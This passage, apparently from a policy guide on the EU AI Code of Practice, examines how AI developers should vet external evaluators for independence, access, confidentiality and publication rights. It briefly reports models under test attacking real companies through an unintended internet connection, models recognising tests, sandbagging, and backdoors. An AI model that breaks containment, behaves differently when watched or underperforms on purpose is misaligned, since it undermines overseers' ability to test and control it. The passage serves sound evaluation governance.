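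Sampling transcripts is a poor way to check containment. Irregular put the rate of incidents at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. At that rate, a reviewer who read 500 randomly chosen transcripts would have at most about a 5% chance of finding an incident. Someone could have found the open connection much more easily by trying to reach an outside website from the test machine before the first run.

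Responsibility was also split between Irregular, which supplied the environment, and Anthropic, which wrote the instructions that told the model it was offline. Each therefore had only half of the information needed to spot the contradiction. A short setup document that both sides check and sign would give each of them all of it.

Irregular argued that some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic, because real attackers use the internet. This is a fair point about external validity, but such access makes monitoring more important. Katie Moussouris, founder of the security firm Luta Security, told Osmonbekov that she was taken aback that the developers had not been watching their models in real time. Time pressure may add to the problem. Irregular described a typical turnaround of 48 to 72 hours, which leaves little time to recheck an environment. That figure is not directly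 comparable with the Code's 20 business days, which also cover designing the test.

A past incident should not automatically disqualify a candidate. AISI also had one and changed its evaluation protocols afterwards, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). In its report, AISI named the models, gave the number and nature of the incidents with timestamps, and committed to an independent review, as The Record noted. A signatory can check such an account against the evaluator's current practice.

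Signatories should also ask about incidents that are not public. In August, Irregular declined to tell The Record whether other clients were affected, so a new customer relying on press coverage that month would not have known about Google's case. Irregular later said it had told all the affected developers in late July.

Signatories also need prompt warning because they commit to reporting serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models to the AI Office within five days of becoming aware of their model's involvement. The contract should give the evaluator a much shorter deadline, such as 24 hours, for telling the signatory about a breach.

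### Confidentiality

The confidentiality condition is the easiest to document, because a signed agreement satisfies it. It applies only if the evaluator needs commercially confidential information, such as details of the model's architecture, training data or release plans. A team that tests a model through an ordinary interface, using published documentation, may not need any.

The evaluator agrees to protect that information, but it reaches its own conclusions and controls the publication of its findings, subject to its confidentiality obligations. The signatory may not store or analyse test inputs and outputs without the evaluator's express permission. This protects the evaluator's secrets, especially its test questions, which lose their value if they end up in training data.

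The agreement also should not stop the evaluator from speaking to the AI Office, for example by banning all contact with regulators. The Code allows evaluators to report directly to the Office on the access and resources they received, and EU law already requires the Office to keep such information confidential.

A confidentiality agreement that covers "all information relating to the model" would also cover the evaluator's results. A candidate could refuse to sign it and still be willing to protect commercial secrets, so the signatory could not fairly call the candidate unqualified just for refusing. A better agreement lists the protected categories of information and specifies when protection ends, for example when the signatory itself publishes the information.

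The agreement should also settle who may see test transcripts after an incident. Irregular recommended arranging this in advance. Otherwise, a confidentiality clause could delay an urgent investigation. Anthropic planned to give METR all its transcripts for an independent review, while withholding most of them from the public to protect the organisations its models had attacked.

### Documents to ask a candidate for

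A signatory can request most of these before it shares anything confidential, but it can't request the setup record until both sides have agreed on the tests.

| Document | What to look for |
|---|---|
| CVs of the people who will do the work | Knowledge of this risk and experience in testing models, among people who are free on the planned dates |
| A past evaluation report on the same risk, redacted if necessary | Sample sizes, failed runs, elicitation methods and stated limits |
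| An outline test plan | The attackers it assumes, and how it would detect deliberate underperformance |
| Security policies, with any certificate or audit report | Coverage of the systems that will hold the model, login details or results |
| A list of subcontractors and hosting companies | The same security and confidentiality terms for each of them |
| A setup record for each test | Permitted targets, internet access, the instructions to the model, and a connection check before every run |
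| An incident history, including unpublished cases | Numbers, dates, causes, and fixes that an outsider can verify |
| An incident procedure | Live monitoring, a named person who can stop a test, and a deadline for telling the signatory |
| A draft confidentiality agreement | A defined list of protected information, and exceptions for the AI Office and incident reviews |

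## Checking independence from the provider

A qualified evaluator must also be "independent external", which Samwald and colleagues define in the chapter's glossary. The person or organisation must have "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the signatory, and must not depend in these ways on the signatory's subsidiaries or associates either. The signatory must also have no other control over what the evaluator concludes or recommends. The evaluator's freedom has to be secured by several means, "including through contractual safeguards and suitable conflict of interest policies".

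The glossary uses "including" to introduce a minimum list rather than examples, and further items may belong on that list. A signatory therefore needs both a contract that protects the evaluator's conclusions and a conflict-of-interest policy. If either is missing, the evaluator does not meet the definition, even if nobody has tried to influence it. The glossary does not specify whose policy this must be, but the evaluator's own is the natural choice because its staff's conflicts are the ones that matter.

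### What counts as dependence

The glossary has no entry for "dependence" or "control". A practical way to check for dependence is to ask what the provider could take away from the evaluator and whether the evaluator could keep operating without it.

An evaluator who takes a fee from a provider can still be independent, since the Code, unlike the rules for the scientific panel, does not exclude people who have a contract with a provider. If every fee disqualified an evaluator, providers could use only evaluators funded by grants, public money or other work, and evaluators are already scarce.

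An evaluator would be operationally dependent on a provider if it relied on the provider's servers, engineers or offices for its daily work and could not easily replace them. Some reliance is unavoidable, because only the provider can supply its unreleased model. The Code requires signatories to give evaluators access and resources for their tests, so the drafters cannot have meant to exclude evaluators for using these in a test.

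Management dependence is easier to recognise. It exists if the provider can appoint or remove the evaluator's directors, or if one of the provider's executives runs the evaluator's board.

The definition extends to the signatory's subsidiaries and associates, but the glossary does not define these either. In EU accounting law, a company's associate is another company that it significantly influences, and the law presumes such influence when it holds at least 20% of the votes. This leaves a gap for companies that own shares in the signatory. For example, a cloud company might own 25% of an AI developer and provide most of an evaluator's income. The developer is the cloud company's associate, not the other way around, so the definition, read literally, lets the evaluator test the developer's models.

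That reading fits poorly with the Code's purpose, so a signatory should not rely on it. A large investor in the developer also stands to gain from a quick release, so an evaluator that depends on the investor could be biased in the same way as one that depends on the developer.

### The cases the definition leaves open

The definition sets no limit on fees. It does not mention free computing credits, donors who own shares in the provider, ties to the provider's competitors, or staff who recently worked for the provider.

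*Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, which the European Commission published on 21 October 2026 after a workshop with outside experts, gives a hint of how the AI Office reads the requirement. The Office wants evaluators to be free from the provider's "managerial, financial or operational influence". "Influence" is broader than "dependence", because a modest fee might give a provider some influence over an evaluator that could easily do without the money. But the Office is developing a scoring system for independence, which suggests that it sees independence as a matter of degree, and it describes its current views as subject to change.

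The following example, with invented figures, shows how much the answer depends on what a signatory counts.

A nonprofit with an annual budget of €10 million accepts €400,000, or 4% of its budget, to test a provider's new model. If the provider never hired it again, the nonprofit might leave a few posts unfilled. A specialist firm gets €1.2 million of its €2 million income, or 60%, from the same provider. Without that customer, it would probably have to lay off more than half its staff. The firm is clearly financially dependent on the provider, while the nonprofit is not in any ordinary sense. This is true even if the firm's staff are honest, because the definition concerns what their employer stands to lose.

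A signatory's fee can be a small share of an organisation's total budget but a large share of its evaluation team's budget. For example, a €400,000 fee would cover 40% of a nonprofit's €1 million annual evaluation budget. The signatory should ask whether the nonprofit would keep the team going without the fee, since its donors may have restricted their grants to other projects.

The provider might also give the nonprofit computing credits that would cost €1.5 million at the provider's public prices. If the nonprofit can use them only to test the provider's model, they are part of the cost of the test and do not make the nonprofit richer. If it can use them for any of its research, they save it whatever it would otherwise have spent on computing, which could be anything from nothing to €1.5 million.

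Finally, suppose that €3 million of the nonprofit's budget comes from a donor who owns shares in the provider.

| What the signatory counts | Amount linked to the provider | Total resources | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fee | €0.4 million | €10 million | 4% |
| The fee, and credits worth €0.3 million to the nonprofit | €0.7 million | €10.3 million | 7% |
| The fee, and credits at their full price | €1.9 million | €11.5 million | 17% |
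| The fee, credits at their full price, and the donor's grant | €4.9 million | €11.5 million | 43% |

The last row overstates the nonprofit's dependence on the provider, because the provider cannot stop the donor's grant. On a literal reading, the grant does not count. But the donor may have a reason to dislike a critical report. If the donor's shares are worth €500 million and the report delays a release, a 1% fall in the share price would cost the donor €5 million, which is more than the annual grant.

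When a donor to a nonprofit evaluator has ties to the provider, the risk to the evaluator's independence depends on the donor's role. A donor who holds a few of the provider's shares through a pension fund has almost no stake in the result, while a founder of the provider who personally approves the nonprofit's grant each year is a serious problem. In cases between these, a signatory can check whether the grant lasts several years, whether the donor is barred from cancelling it over a finding, and whether a rule keeps the donor out of decisions about evaluations.

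Donors sometimes move their shares in the provider into a charitable foundation so that they no longer profit personally. This removes one conflict of interest, but if the foundation keeps the shares and pays its grants out of them, its budget depends on the provider's value, and the nonprofit's future funding may too. Selling the shares would address both conflicts.

When the evaluator is an organisation, the definition applies to the organisation, so one employee's shares in the provider do not make it dependent. Its conflict-of-interest policy therefore has to cover individuals' ties to the provider, including recent employment. If the policy is only a general promise to act with integrity, the signatory has little evidence that anyone checks whether team members own shares in the provider, have deferred pay from it or are looking for a job there.

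### Rules for auditors in other fields

EU law has more precise independence rules for two kinds of auditor. Article 37(3) of the Digital Services Act specifies who may carry out the yearly audits of very large online platforms and search engines. A 2014 regulation and an accompanying directive set the rules for financial auditors of listed companies, banks and insurers. Neither set binds evaluators under the Code, and both concern audits rather than tests of a model, but they show what a more precise definition could contain.

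| Question | The Code | Digital Services Act, Article 37(3) | EU rules on financial audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of income from one client | No figure | No figure | Above 15% for three years in a row, the client's audit committee must review the auditor's independence |
| Fees that depend on the result | No specific rule | Ban | Ban |
| Other work for the client | No specific rule | No non-audit services on related matters for 12 months before and after the audit | Ban on many services, and a cap on fees for most others |
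| Years with the same client | No limit | 10 in a row | Generally 10, with exceptions |
| Auditors who take a job with the client | No specific rule | No specific rule | Two-year wait before a lead auditor takes a key management post |

Under the 15% standard, the nonprofit in the example could take up to €1.5 million a year in fees from the provider. The specialist firm is at four times the threshold, but financial audit law would not disqualify it immediately. The client's audit committee would have to discuss the threat to independence and consider asking another auditor to review the work. If the fees stayed above the threshold, the committee could let the original auditor continue for at most two more years.

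A strict 15% cap would be hard to apply to AI evaluation. An organisation funded entirely by equal client fees needs at least seven clients to stay below 15%, since with six, each would provide nearly 17% of its income. Few companies have models that require external evaluation for systemic risk, and an evaluator would have to win most of them as clients. A new firm with one customer would be at 100%. A cap could therefore favour large consultancies, because their other income makes any single fee a smaller share of the total.

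The percentage of a consultancy's income that comes from a provider is a poor measure of its incentives. A firm with an income of €1 billion that earns €50 million from a provider gets only 5% of its income from that client, but it still has a strong incentive to keep the client happy. The Digital Services Act's rule on non-audit services is meant for such cases. NTIA's *Ecosystem Requirements*, a US government paper on holding AI developers to account, explains that an auditor's independence under the Act depends partly on the types of service it provided during the previous 12 months.

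An evaluator that helped design a provider's safeguards against misuse should not then judge how well they work, because it would be assessing its own work, even if its fee is small and its contract impeccable. The Digital Services Act bars auditors from doing this kind of work for a company they audit in the year before the audit and the year after it. A signatory could adopt the same rule in its contracts with evaluators.

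The ban on contingent fees would also be easy to adopt, and the Code's requirement for contractual safeguards probably implies it already. A bonus for a favourable result would obviously violate the ban. A contract can have a similar effect without mentioning results, for instance by making the final instalment due on the day the model is released. An evaluator that delays the release by finding a serious problem would then be paid later. Tying payment to delivery of the report is safer.

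The ten-year limit matters less for now because the field is young. The two-year wait before an auditor can join a client is more relevant, since evaluators and AI developers recruit from the same small group of researchers.

### AEF-1, a standard from evaluators themselves

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has written its own standard for outside testing. AEF-1, whose full title is *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, runs to about 19 pages and comes with a checklist that evaluators can publish with their results. The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman examined its rules on independence in December 2026. According to Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, they include these provisions:

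- **Control (section 2.2):** the provider did not exercise organisational or financial control over the evaluator.
- **Conflicts of interest (section 2.4):** the evaluator clearly disclosed potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation.
- **Shareholdings (section 2.4(3)):** the evaluator discloses any equity stake that a competitor of the provider holds in it.
- **Current jobs (section 2.4(5)):** the evaluator states whether any of its staff on the evaluation also work for the provider or a direct competitor.

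An evaluator either meets the rule on control or fails it. The provisions in section 2.4 rely on disclosure, which lets readers see a conflict of interest but does not remove it.

AEF-1 also differs from the Code in testing whether the provider controls the evaluator, rather than whether the evaluator depends on the provider. The firm that earns 60% of its income from one provider could argue that the provider has exercised no control because it has never told the firm what to do, but the firm could not plausibly claim to be financially independent. A completed AEF-1 checklist is useful evidence for a signatory, but it does not prove that the evaluator meets the Code's definition.

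The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September with more than 100 signatories, sets out further conditions. It came after several AI companies had said they would bring in embedded evaluators, who get employee-like access over an extended period. The letter proposes that frontier AI companies should not own or govern the organisations that evaluate them, that these organisations should have no other significant commercial business with the companies, and that no payment or reward should depend on the findings. It also calls for protection against retaliation, including lawsuits, and for funding that continues when the results are unflattering.

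The letter cites AEF-1 as an example of how to codify such conditions and links to early uses by METR, Transluce (which studies the behaviour of AI systems) and SecureBio (which works on biological risks).

### Bak-Coleman's criticisms

Bak-Coleman's dispute with the forum began before he had looked at AEF-1. In a post of 28 November, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), he argued that wealthy investors in AI companies also fund charities that fund evaluators, and that staff move between all three. He asked whether anyone would trust a similar arrangement between oil companies and the groups that monitor them.

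Bak-Coleman also judged the evaluators by their own standard. The test in METR's conflict-of-interest policy is whether a reasonable outsider would have "materially less trust in the assessment" if METR published every detail of a conflict. He thinks the network of donors and former colleagues fails this test. His evidence shows that the connections exist, but not that any of them changed a result. He would reply that this standard is too demanding, because he is concerned with whether the public can trust the structure, whatever the motives of the people in it.

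People involved in the forum responded to that post by directing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. His second post, a critique of AEF-1, opens with an invented example. The founder of an AI company gives his shares to his sister and leaves to start an evaluation organisation with money from their father's charity. The father is also an investor in the AI company. The founder then tests the AI company while his sister offers him a job there. Bak-Coleman says no specific question on AEF-1's checklist would catch any of these conflicts.

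His strongest criticism is that the checklist covers only people who work for the provider at the time of the evaluation, so it misses those who left last month, have just finished a consulting contract or are negotiating a job. Rules in other fields also cover earlier ties. The scientific journal *PNAS*, for example, counts competing interests that arose in the 48 months before an author submits an article.

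Bak-Coleman gives three real cases. One member of the team that assessed Anthropic before its stock market listing was in talks with the company about a job, while the AEF-1 checklist correctly recorded that nobody on the team worked for Anthropic. A researcher who had consulted for OpenAI on the persuasion risks of AI later co-authored a Transluce report that evaluated OpenAI's GPT-4o. A third researcher left OpenAI for METR and worked on a report that assessed OpenAI, but the checklist did not include his previous job.

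METR seems to have disclosed the job talks with Anthropic voluntarily, which makes the case less damning than it first appears. Bak-Coleman's source is the disclosure section of METR's own assessment, and the question about current employment did not require METR to mention the talks. But a rule is weak if it works only when evaluators disclose more than the checklist requires. A second question, on jobs and consulting in the past four years and any discussions about future work, would fix this.

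Bak-Coleman's second criticism is that the rule on control applies only to the provider whose system the evaluator is testing. OpenAI could control an evaluator that assesses Anthropic, and vice versa, without breaking section 2.2. He cites Goodfire, which OpenAI announced as one of its embedded assessors in November 2026. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still has the shares, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose them. He points out that the announcements do not show that Anthropic controls Goodfire.

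The Code has the same gap. An evaluator owned by a signatory's biggest rival doesn't depend on the signatory, so it counts as independent under the glossary definition. It might be too harsh, which would cost the signatory money but is less dangerous to the public than leniency. If each company is assessed by an evaluator the other owns, though, both may expect lenient treatment in return for giving it. A rival's evaluator could also pass on commercial secrets, which is a good reason to refuse one under the Code's confidentiality condition.

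In its open letter, the forum goes further than section 2.2 and opposes any frontier AI company owning or governing embedded evaluators. A minority stake like the one in Goodfire may not be covered. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology offer a possible model for such cases. When they write medical guidelines, they treat ties to competitors as relevant, and panel members with such ties can join the discussion but cannot vote on the affected recommendations. An evaluator could likewise keep staff with such ties away from the final conclusions.

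Bak-Coleman also objects that the standard lets donors have undisclosed stakes in AI companies and that it draws on almost none of the research on conflicts of interest. By his count, nearly all of its 39 references are specific to AI, and about a third are self-citations.

Section 2.4 of AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts in general, and most readers would consider a job offer from the provider a potential conflict. The specific questions could be reminders that do not limit this general duty, which is a reasonable answer to some of the criticism. Bak-Coleman, however, claims only that no specific question would prompt the disclosure. He appears to be right, and evaluators may leave out a job offer because people filling in a form tend to answer the questions on it.

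A ban on recent employees would be harder to justify than disclosure. Former staff of AI companies know how the models work and where earlier tests went wrong, so a team without them might be less able to detect a problem. Disclosure takes almost no effort. A signatory can ask for it regardless of what AEF-1 requires, and then decide case by case whether someone should work on a different evaluation.

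### The wish to be invited back

None of these rules removes an evaluator's interest in future work with the provider. An organisation that takes no fee and has no shareholders still needs access to unreleased models, which in most cases only the provider can grant. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that, without uniform rules, external evaluators face a "lopsided power dynamic" with the companies they assess.

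The current fee is a poor measure of this influence. Suppose the nonprofit in the earlier example expects to test five more of the provider's models for €400,000 each, a total of €2 million. If a critical report lowers its chance of keeping that work from 90% to 50%, its expected loss is €800,000, twice the fee for the report. Losing access may matter even more to a research group, because its publications, recruitment and influence on policy all depend on seeing new models early.

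This pressure can bias an evaluation even if the report contains nothing false. An evaluator might drop a test the provider considers unfair, spend less time on an ambiguous result or describe a serious weakness as a "limitation". Each choice can look reasonable by itself, which makes the effect hard for an outsider to detect.

In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl draws a warning from the credit rating agencies that banks paid to rate packages of loans before the 2008 crash. If an employee of one agency thought a package did not deserve the top rating, the bank could take it to a more compliant agency. Government certification of the agencies did not prevent this, and the penalties came too late and were too small to outweigh the business an agency would have lost by refusing the top rating.

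Scholl criticises an American proposal for licensed private verifiers, but the comparison also applies to the Code, since the provider selects the evaluator. Some differences favour the Code, since a signatory must explain its choice to the AI Office and an evaluator's result does not by itself permit a release. Qualified evaluators are also scarce, so a provider that drops one may struggle to replace it. However, this scarcity protects evaluators less than it might, because the Code exempts providers from external evaluation if they search for an evaluator and find none.

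One possible remedy is to stop individual providers from paying evaluators. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), the companies that promised to embed evaluators had not settled how to fund them. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a common fund that frontier AI companies would pay into and the Frontier Model Forum would help start.

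A common fund would make it harder for a provider to punish an evaluator financially. Suppose five companies contribute equally to a fund that pays all of an evaluator's costs. Each company supplies 20% of the evaluator's income, which is above the financial auditors' threshold, but none of them can withdraw its share in response to a bad report. The evaluator would instead depend on the industry, which is a concern if an industry body also decides who gets the money. Each provider could still refuse to give a particular evaluator further access.

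Contracts can reduce that problem if they keep future access from depending on what the evaluator reports. A signatory could engage an evaluator for its next three models, or for three years, and agree to end the contract early only for specific reasons, such as a security breach. While writing its first two reports, the evaluator would know that it would not lose the next job because of its findings. The incentive to please the signatory would return as the contract neared its end, unless the contract ruled out renewal. But there are so few qualified evaluators that a ban on renewal could leave the signatory without a good one.

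Signatories can also engage several evaluators for the same risk, as the forum's letter recommends. If two teams test a model for cyber offence and one misses a weakness that the other finds, the signatory and the AI Office can see the difference. A team that expects a comparison has more reason to report what it found. This works less well if both teams want to be invited back and each knows that the other does too.

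Although the Code does not require it, a signatory could also keep a record of every evaluator it stops using, with the reason and the date of that evaluator's last critical finding, and include the record in the Model Report. If a signatory replaced three evaluators in a row soon after they reported serious problems, the AI Office would have grounds to ask whether the fourth was free to report such problems.

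## Access, time and freedom to publish

A signatory that appoints a qualified and independent evaluator must give that evaluator "adequate access, information, time, and other resources". Samwald and colleagues put this duty in Appendix 3.5 and the details in Appendix 3.4, which also covers the signatory's internal testers. An outside evaluator can therefore ask what the internal team receives and use that as a starting point. A signatory may have good security reasons for giving outsiders less, but it should be able to explain them.

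### What each kind of access reveals

Anyone who uses a chatbot has "black-box" access, which means sending prompts and reading the answers. Appendix 3.4 calls for deeper access "as appropriate", and gives these examples:

| Access to | What it is | What an evaluator can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Chains-of-thought | Text in which the model works through a problem before it answers | Whether it failed for lack of skill, refused, or held back on purpose |
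| Logits | The raw scores the model gives every possible next word or word fragment before it picks one | How likely the model is to give a dangerous answer that it has not yet given |
| Activations | The numbers the model computes internally as it processes a prompt | Signs that it has recognised a test, even if it writes nothing about this |
| Gradients | Measures of how a small change to the prompt or the parameters would change the output | Which prompts, or how little retraining, would defeat the safeguards |
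| The version with the fewest safeguards | Often a "helpful-only" version, which rarely refuses | What an attacker could obtain after getting round the safeguards |

Logits save an evaluator a lot of sampling. To turn them into probabilities, the model raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. If a model can start its reply to a dangerous request only with a refusal or a harmful answer, and the refusal's logit is 6.9 points higher, a refusal is about 1,000 times as likely (e^6.9 ≈ 992), so the model starts a harmful answer about once in 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who can see the logits can work this out from one prompt, while one who sees only the answers would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. The calculation is more complicated for real replies, which run to many words. Rare harmful answers matter because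 an attacker with a simple script can make 3,000 attempts in an afternoon.

Access to activations matters most when testing for loss of control. A model may behave well in a test because it has recognised the test. An evaluator can see this if the model mentions it in its chain-of-thought, but Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests models for loss of control, warns that models can also recognise a test without putting it into words. It argues that evaluators therefore need "white-box" access, meaning access to the model's internal workings. They can then look for signs of test awareness in the activations and suppress them while the model runs, a technique known as steering. If the model behaves worse under steering, its good behaviour in the ordinary test was weak evidence of safety.

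Testing the version with the fewest safeguards helps evaluators distinguish a lack of capability from a refusal to answer. Suppose the released version answers 2 of 100 questions about growing a dangerous pathogen, while this "helpful-only" version answers 70 correctly. Testing only the released version would miss most of that capability, and public safety depends on safeguards that a clever prompt might bypass. Signatories need both results because they also have to assess how well their safeguards withstand attack.

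### Information about the model

Signatories must also give evaluators relevant information about the model, as appropriate for the risk and the test method. Appendix 3.4 mentions the model's specifications, relevant training data, test sets and past evaluation results.

The specifications include the system prompt, the instructions a provider gives the model before a user types anything. A model that will not discuss a toxin may lack the knowledge, or it may be following an instruction in its system prompt. An evaluator who has read the prompt can test the model with and without that instruction.

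Access to the training data helps evaluators decide what to test. If the data includes thousands of virology papers, a model's low score on virology questions should make them doubt their test. They can also check whether the data contains their test questions.

With access to the signatory's past results, external evaluators can also check their own. If the signatory's team got the model to complete 40% of a set of hacking tasks and the evaluators manage only 15% on comparable tasks, the evaluators have probably missed a technique. Without the earlier result, they might report 15% in good faith.

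### Computing power and people

The Code gives 20 business days as an example of the time for an evaluation. So that evaluators can use this time well, Appendix 3.4 also calls for computing budgets that allow long, parallel and repeated runs.

If an evaluator gives the model five attempts at each of 100 tasks and allows two hours per attempt, the test could take 1,000 hours. Running the attempts one at a time would take almost 42 days, but 20 business days are only 28 calendar days. Running 20 at a time would take about two days. Limiting how many requests an evaluator can send at once may therefore undermine a test as badly as shortening the deadline, so the contract should specify both the request limit and the deadline.

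Evaluators must also have enough staff, though the signatory may rely on the evaluators' assurance that they do. Signatories must also give them engineering support, including help finding software bugs and refusals that make a model look less capable than it is. A prompt reply from a support engineer can prevent a day of wasted tests on a broken connection.

### How much access is adequate

The appendices do not specify which models require access to gradients and which require only a list of prompts and answers. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) proposes three access levels to fill this gap, each adding to the one before it.

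| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and answers, chains-of-thought, the helpful-only version, versions from different stages of training, and the option to turn off filters | The system prompt, topics covered in the training data, statements about internal results, and how the safeguards work | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and models with low systemic risk |
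| AL2 | Retraining on the evaluator's own data, probabilities for each word, control over how the model picks words, and the filters' responses | Settings the model runs with, and detailed internal test methods | At least 20 business days | Models with significantly greater capabilities |
| AL3 | Full activations, gradients and logits, and direct access to the filters | A detailed breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | Very large jumps in capability, or a release that depends on the results |

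Charnock and colleagues match these levels to the Code's glossary, which defines "appropriate" measures as suitable and necessary, whether they follow best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. They treat AL1 as best practice, and therefore as the minimum under the Code, but add that best practice will not always be enough to comply.

For most models that need an outside evaluator, AL1 is probably too low. Minor updates that are no riskier than their predecessors are usually exempt, so most of the remaining models have new capabilities, for which Charnock and colleagues themselves suggest AL2 or AL3. In the chapter's recitals, signatories also recognise that appropriate measures will often mean at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. "Best practice" is also a weak minimum because the glossary defines it by what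 providers accept, so if every provider gave outsiders little access, that would become best practice.

### Evidence that access falls short

Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators usually had only black-box access, little verifiable technical information, and days rather than weeks for their tests. Evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week with each model, which falls short even of AL1. The researchers found no company that had told evaluators more about its training data than AL1 requires, and no case in which outsiders had tried white-box methods on a closed model, one whose parameters the company keeps private.

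This evidence dates from 2025 and earlier, before the Commission could enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It also comes from public documents, so companies may have given more access than they reported, as Charnock and colleagues acknowledge. Charnock and colleagues call the 20 business days a requirement, but the Code gives the figure only as an example. A signatory that allowed only a week, a quarter of the suggested time, would not automatically breach the Code, but it would need a good reason.

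They conclude that AL2 is "clearly within reach" for leading companies, citing earlier cases in which companies let outsiders retrain a model on their own data, adjust how it picks words or see its word probabilities. These examples come from different companies and years, so they show that each element is feasible but not that any company has provided all of them together.

Companies' main objection to deeper access is security. For instance, word probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design. Charnock and colleagues recommend keeping the model on the company's own servers and letting evaluators use the deeper tools through a controlled interface. Other industries protect secrets with temporary accounts, logs of who opened which file, and rooms where visitors can read documents but not copy them. Charnock and colleagues also suggest that companies appoint one employee as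 the evaluators' contact, since setting up access takes staff time that companies may not have planned for.

One kind of access cannot fully replace another. An evaluator may never find a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off) by prompting the model, even with a complete description of the training data. But a company that can't give evaluators more time can compensate a little by giving them access to word probabilities, which lets them reach the same precision with fewer runs.

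More time also has a drawback, because the model may change during those four weeks. An evaluator who starts with an early version could end up describing a model that nobody will use. The signatory could avoid this by reserving the last few days to repeat the most important tests on the version it intends to release.

### Access after release

The access described so far ends with the evaluation. Under Measure 3.5, signatories must also give an "adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access while the model is on the market, as part of monitoring its risks. These evaluators can study three things:

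- the version on the market that is most capable in relation to the risk
- that version's chains-of-thought, if available
- the matching version with the fewest safeguards, along with its chains-of-thought if available

The signatory can provide this access through a programming interface, on its premises, on hardware it supplies, or by letting anyone download the parameters. Measure 3.5 does not mention activations, gradients or logits. Evaluators who test the model after release may therefore be able to see less than those who tested it beforehand.

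Under Appendix 3.5, the signatory engages an evaluator before release to test for a particular risk, and must check that the evaluator meets the Code's three conditions for adequate qualification. Under Measure 3.5, evaluators apply for access after release, and the signatory selects them using criteria it sets and publishes. A doctoral student with a promising idea and no record in model evaluation would fail the qualification test in Appendix 3.5 but might be a good choice under Measure 3.5. Evaluators must be independent of the signatory in both cases.

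A signatory that looks for an evaluator before release and finds none can go ahead without one. Measure 3.5 has no exemption for a failed search, only for a model that is no riskier than a safe reference model for the same risk.

Signatories may set different criteria, numbers and security measures for each kind of access. For example, a company could let 50 teams test the version on sale but only five test the helpful-only version, in a secure room. The Code does not define an "adequate number" or specify where signatories should publish the criteria. A team that wants access can look on the signatory's website and, if the criteria aren't there, ask for them in writing. A signatory with no criteria to send has not met the requirement to publish them.

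### Who may read the test data

Before a model is released, a signatory needs the evaluator's express permission to store or analyse test data. After release, signatories may access, store and analyse evaluation results, but only to assess and mitigate systemic risk, and they must not train their models on the test data without the evaluator's express permission.

The stricter rule can make a test less safe. In 2026, models under test attacked real companies, which showed why someone should monitor a dangerous test as it runs. Without the evaluator's permission, the provider cannot store or analyse the traffic to spot an attack. The evaluator could do all the monitoring itself or give the provider limited permission, for example to scan the traffic and keep the logs for 30 days, only to detect attacks on real targets.

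### Protection from retaliation

After release, signatories promise not to take "legal or technical retaliation" against independent external evaluators for their testing or for publishing their findings. A lawsuit would be an example of legal retaliation, and blocking an evaluator's account an example of technical retaliation. Evaluators have this protection as long as they:

- do not intentionally disrupt the model's availability, unless the signatory expressly permits it
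- do not intentionally access, change or use confidential user data in breach of EU law, and if they come across such data, collect only what they need, keep it to themselves and delete it as soon as the law allows
- do not deliberately use their access to do anything that seriously endangers the public
- do not use their findings to threaten anyone, though publishing under an agreed policy and timetable does not count as a threat
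- follow the signatory's public procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities.

The first three conditions apply only to intentional conduct, so an evaluator whose test accidentally escapes its sandbox would not lose the protection for that reason alone. Careless testing could still have other legal consequences.

The promise covers only legal and technical action against an evaluator, not commercial retaliation. A signatory can still decline to rehire an evaluator after a critical report, so the promise does not remove the pressure on evaluators who want to be hired again.

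### How long a provider can delay publication

A signatory must state in its disclosure procedure that it cannot delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings. These six weeks give the company time to fix a weakness before criminals read about it. A longer delay must be exceptionally necessary, for instance because publication would materially increase the systemic risk. The Code does not specify who decides whether a case is exceptional.

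This limit appears only in Measure 3.5, so it protects evaluators who have access after release. For evaluations before release, Measure 7.4 applies, and the signatory includes any available reports by outside evaluators in its Model Report. It must respect confidentiality obligations and let evaluators control how their findings are published. Including a report does not imply that the signatory agrees with it.

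Measure 7.4 prevents a signatory from publishing a report against the evaluator's wishes, but it is less clear that the evaluator can publish if the signatory objects, because the evaluator's contract may contain a broad confidentiality clause. Suppose a team's contract requires the provider's approval for any publication, and in May the team finds a serious weakness in a model due for release in June. The provider could withhold approval until the autumn without exceeding the 30-day limit, which does not apply to the evaluation.

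After the release, the team might be able to publish another way, by applying for access under Measure 3.5, reproducing the finding on the public version, and relying on the 30-day limit. However, the signatory chooses whom to admit, and the weakness may be gone by then. If the signatory fixed it the day before launch, the public might never learn that the model was nearly released with it.

| Protection | Before release | After release |
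|---|---|---|
| Storing and analysing test data | Only with the evaluator's express permission | Allowed, but only to assess and mitigate systemic risk |
| Training on test data | Only with permission, because training involves storing the data | Only with express permission |
| Legal and technical retaliation | No specific rule | Ban, subject to the five conditions |
| Delay to publication | No time limit | 30 business days, or longer in exceptional cases |
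| Control of the evaluator's report | Evaluator controls publication, subject to confidentiality | No separate rule |

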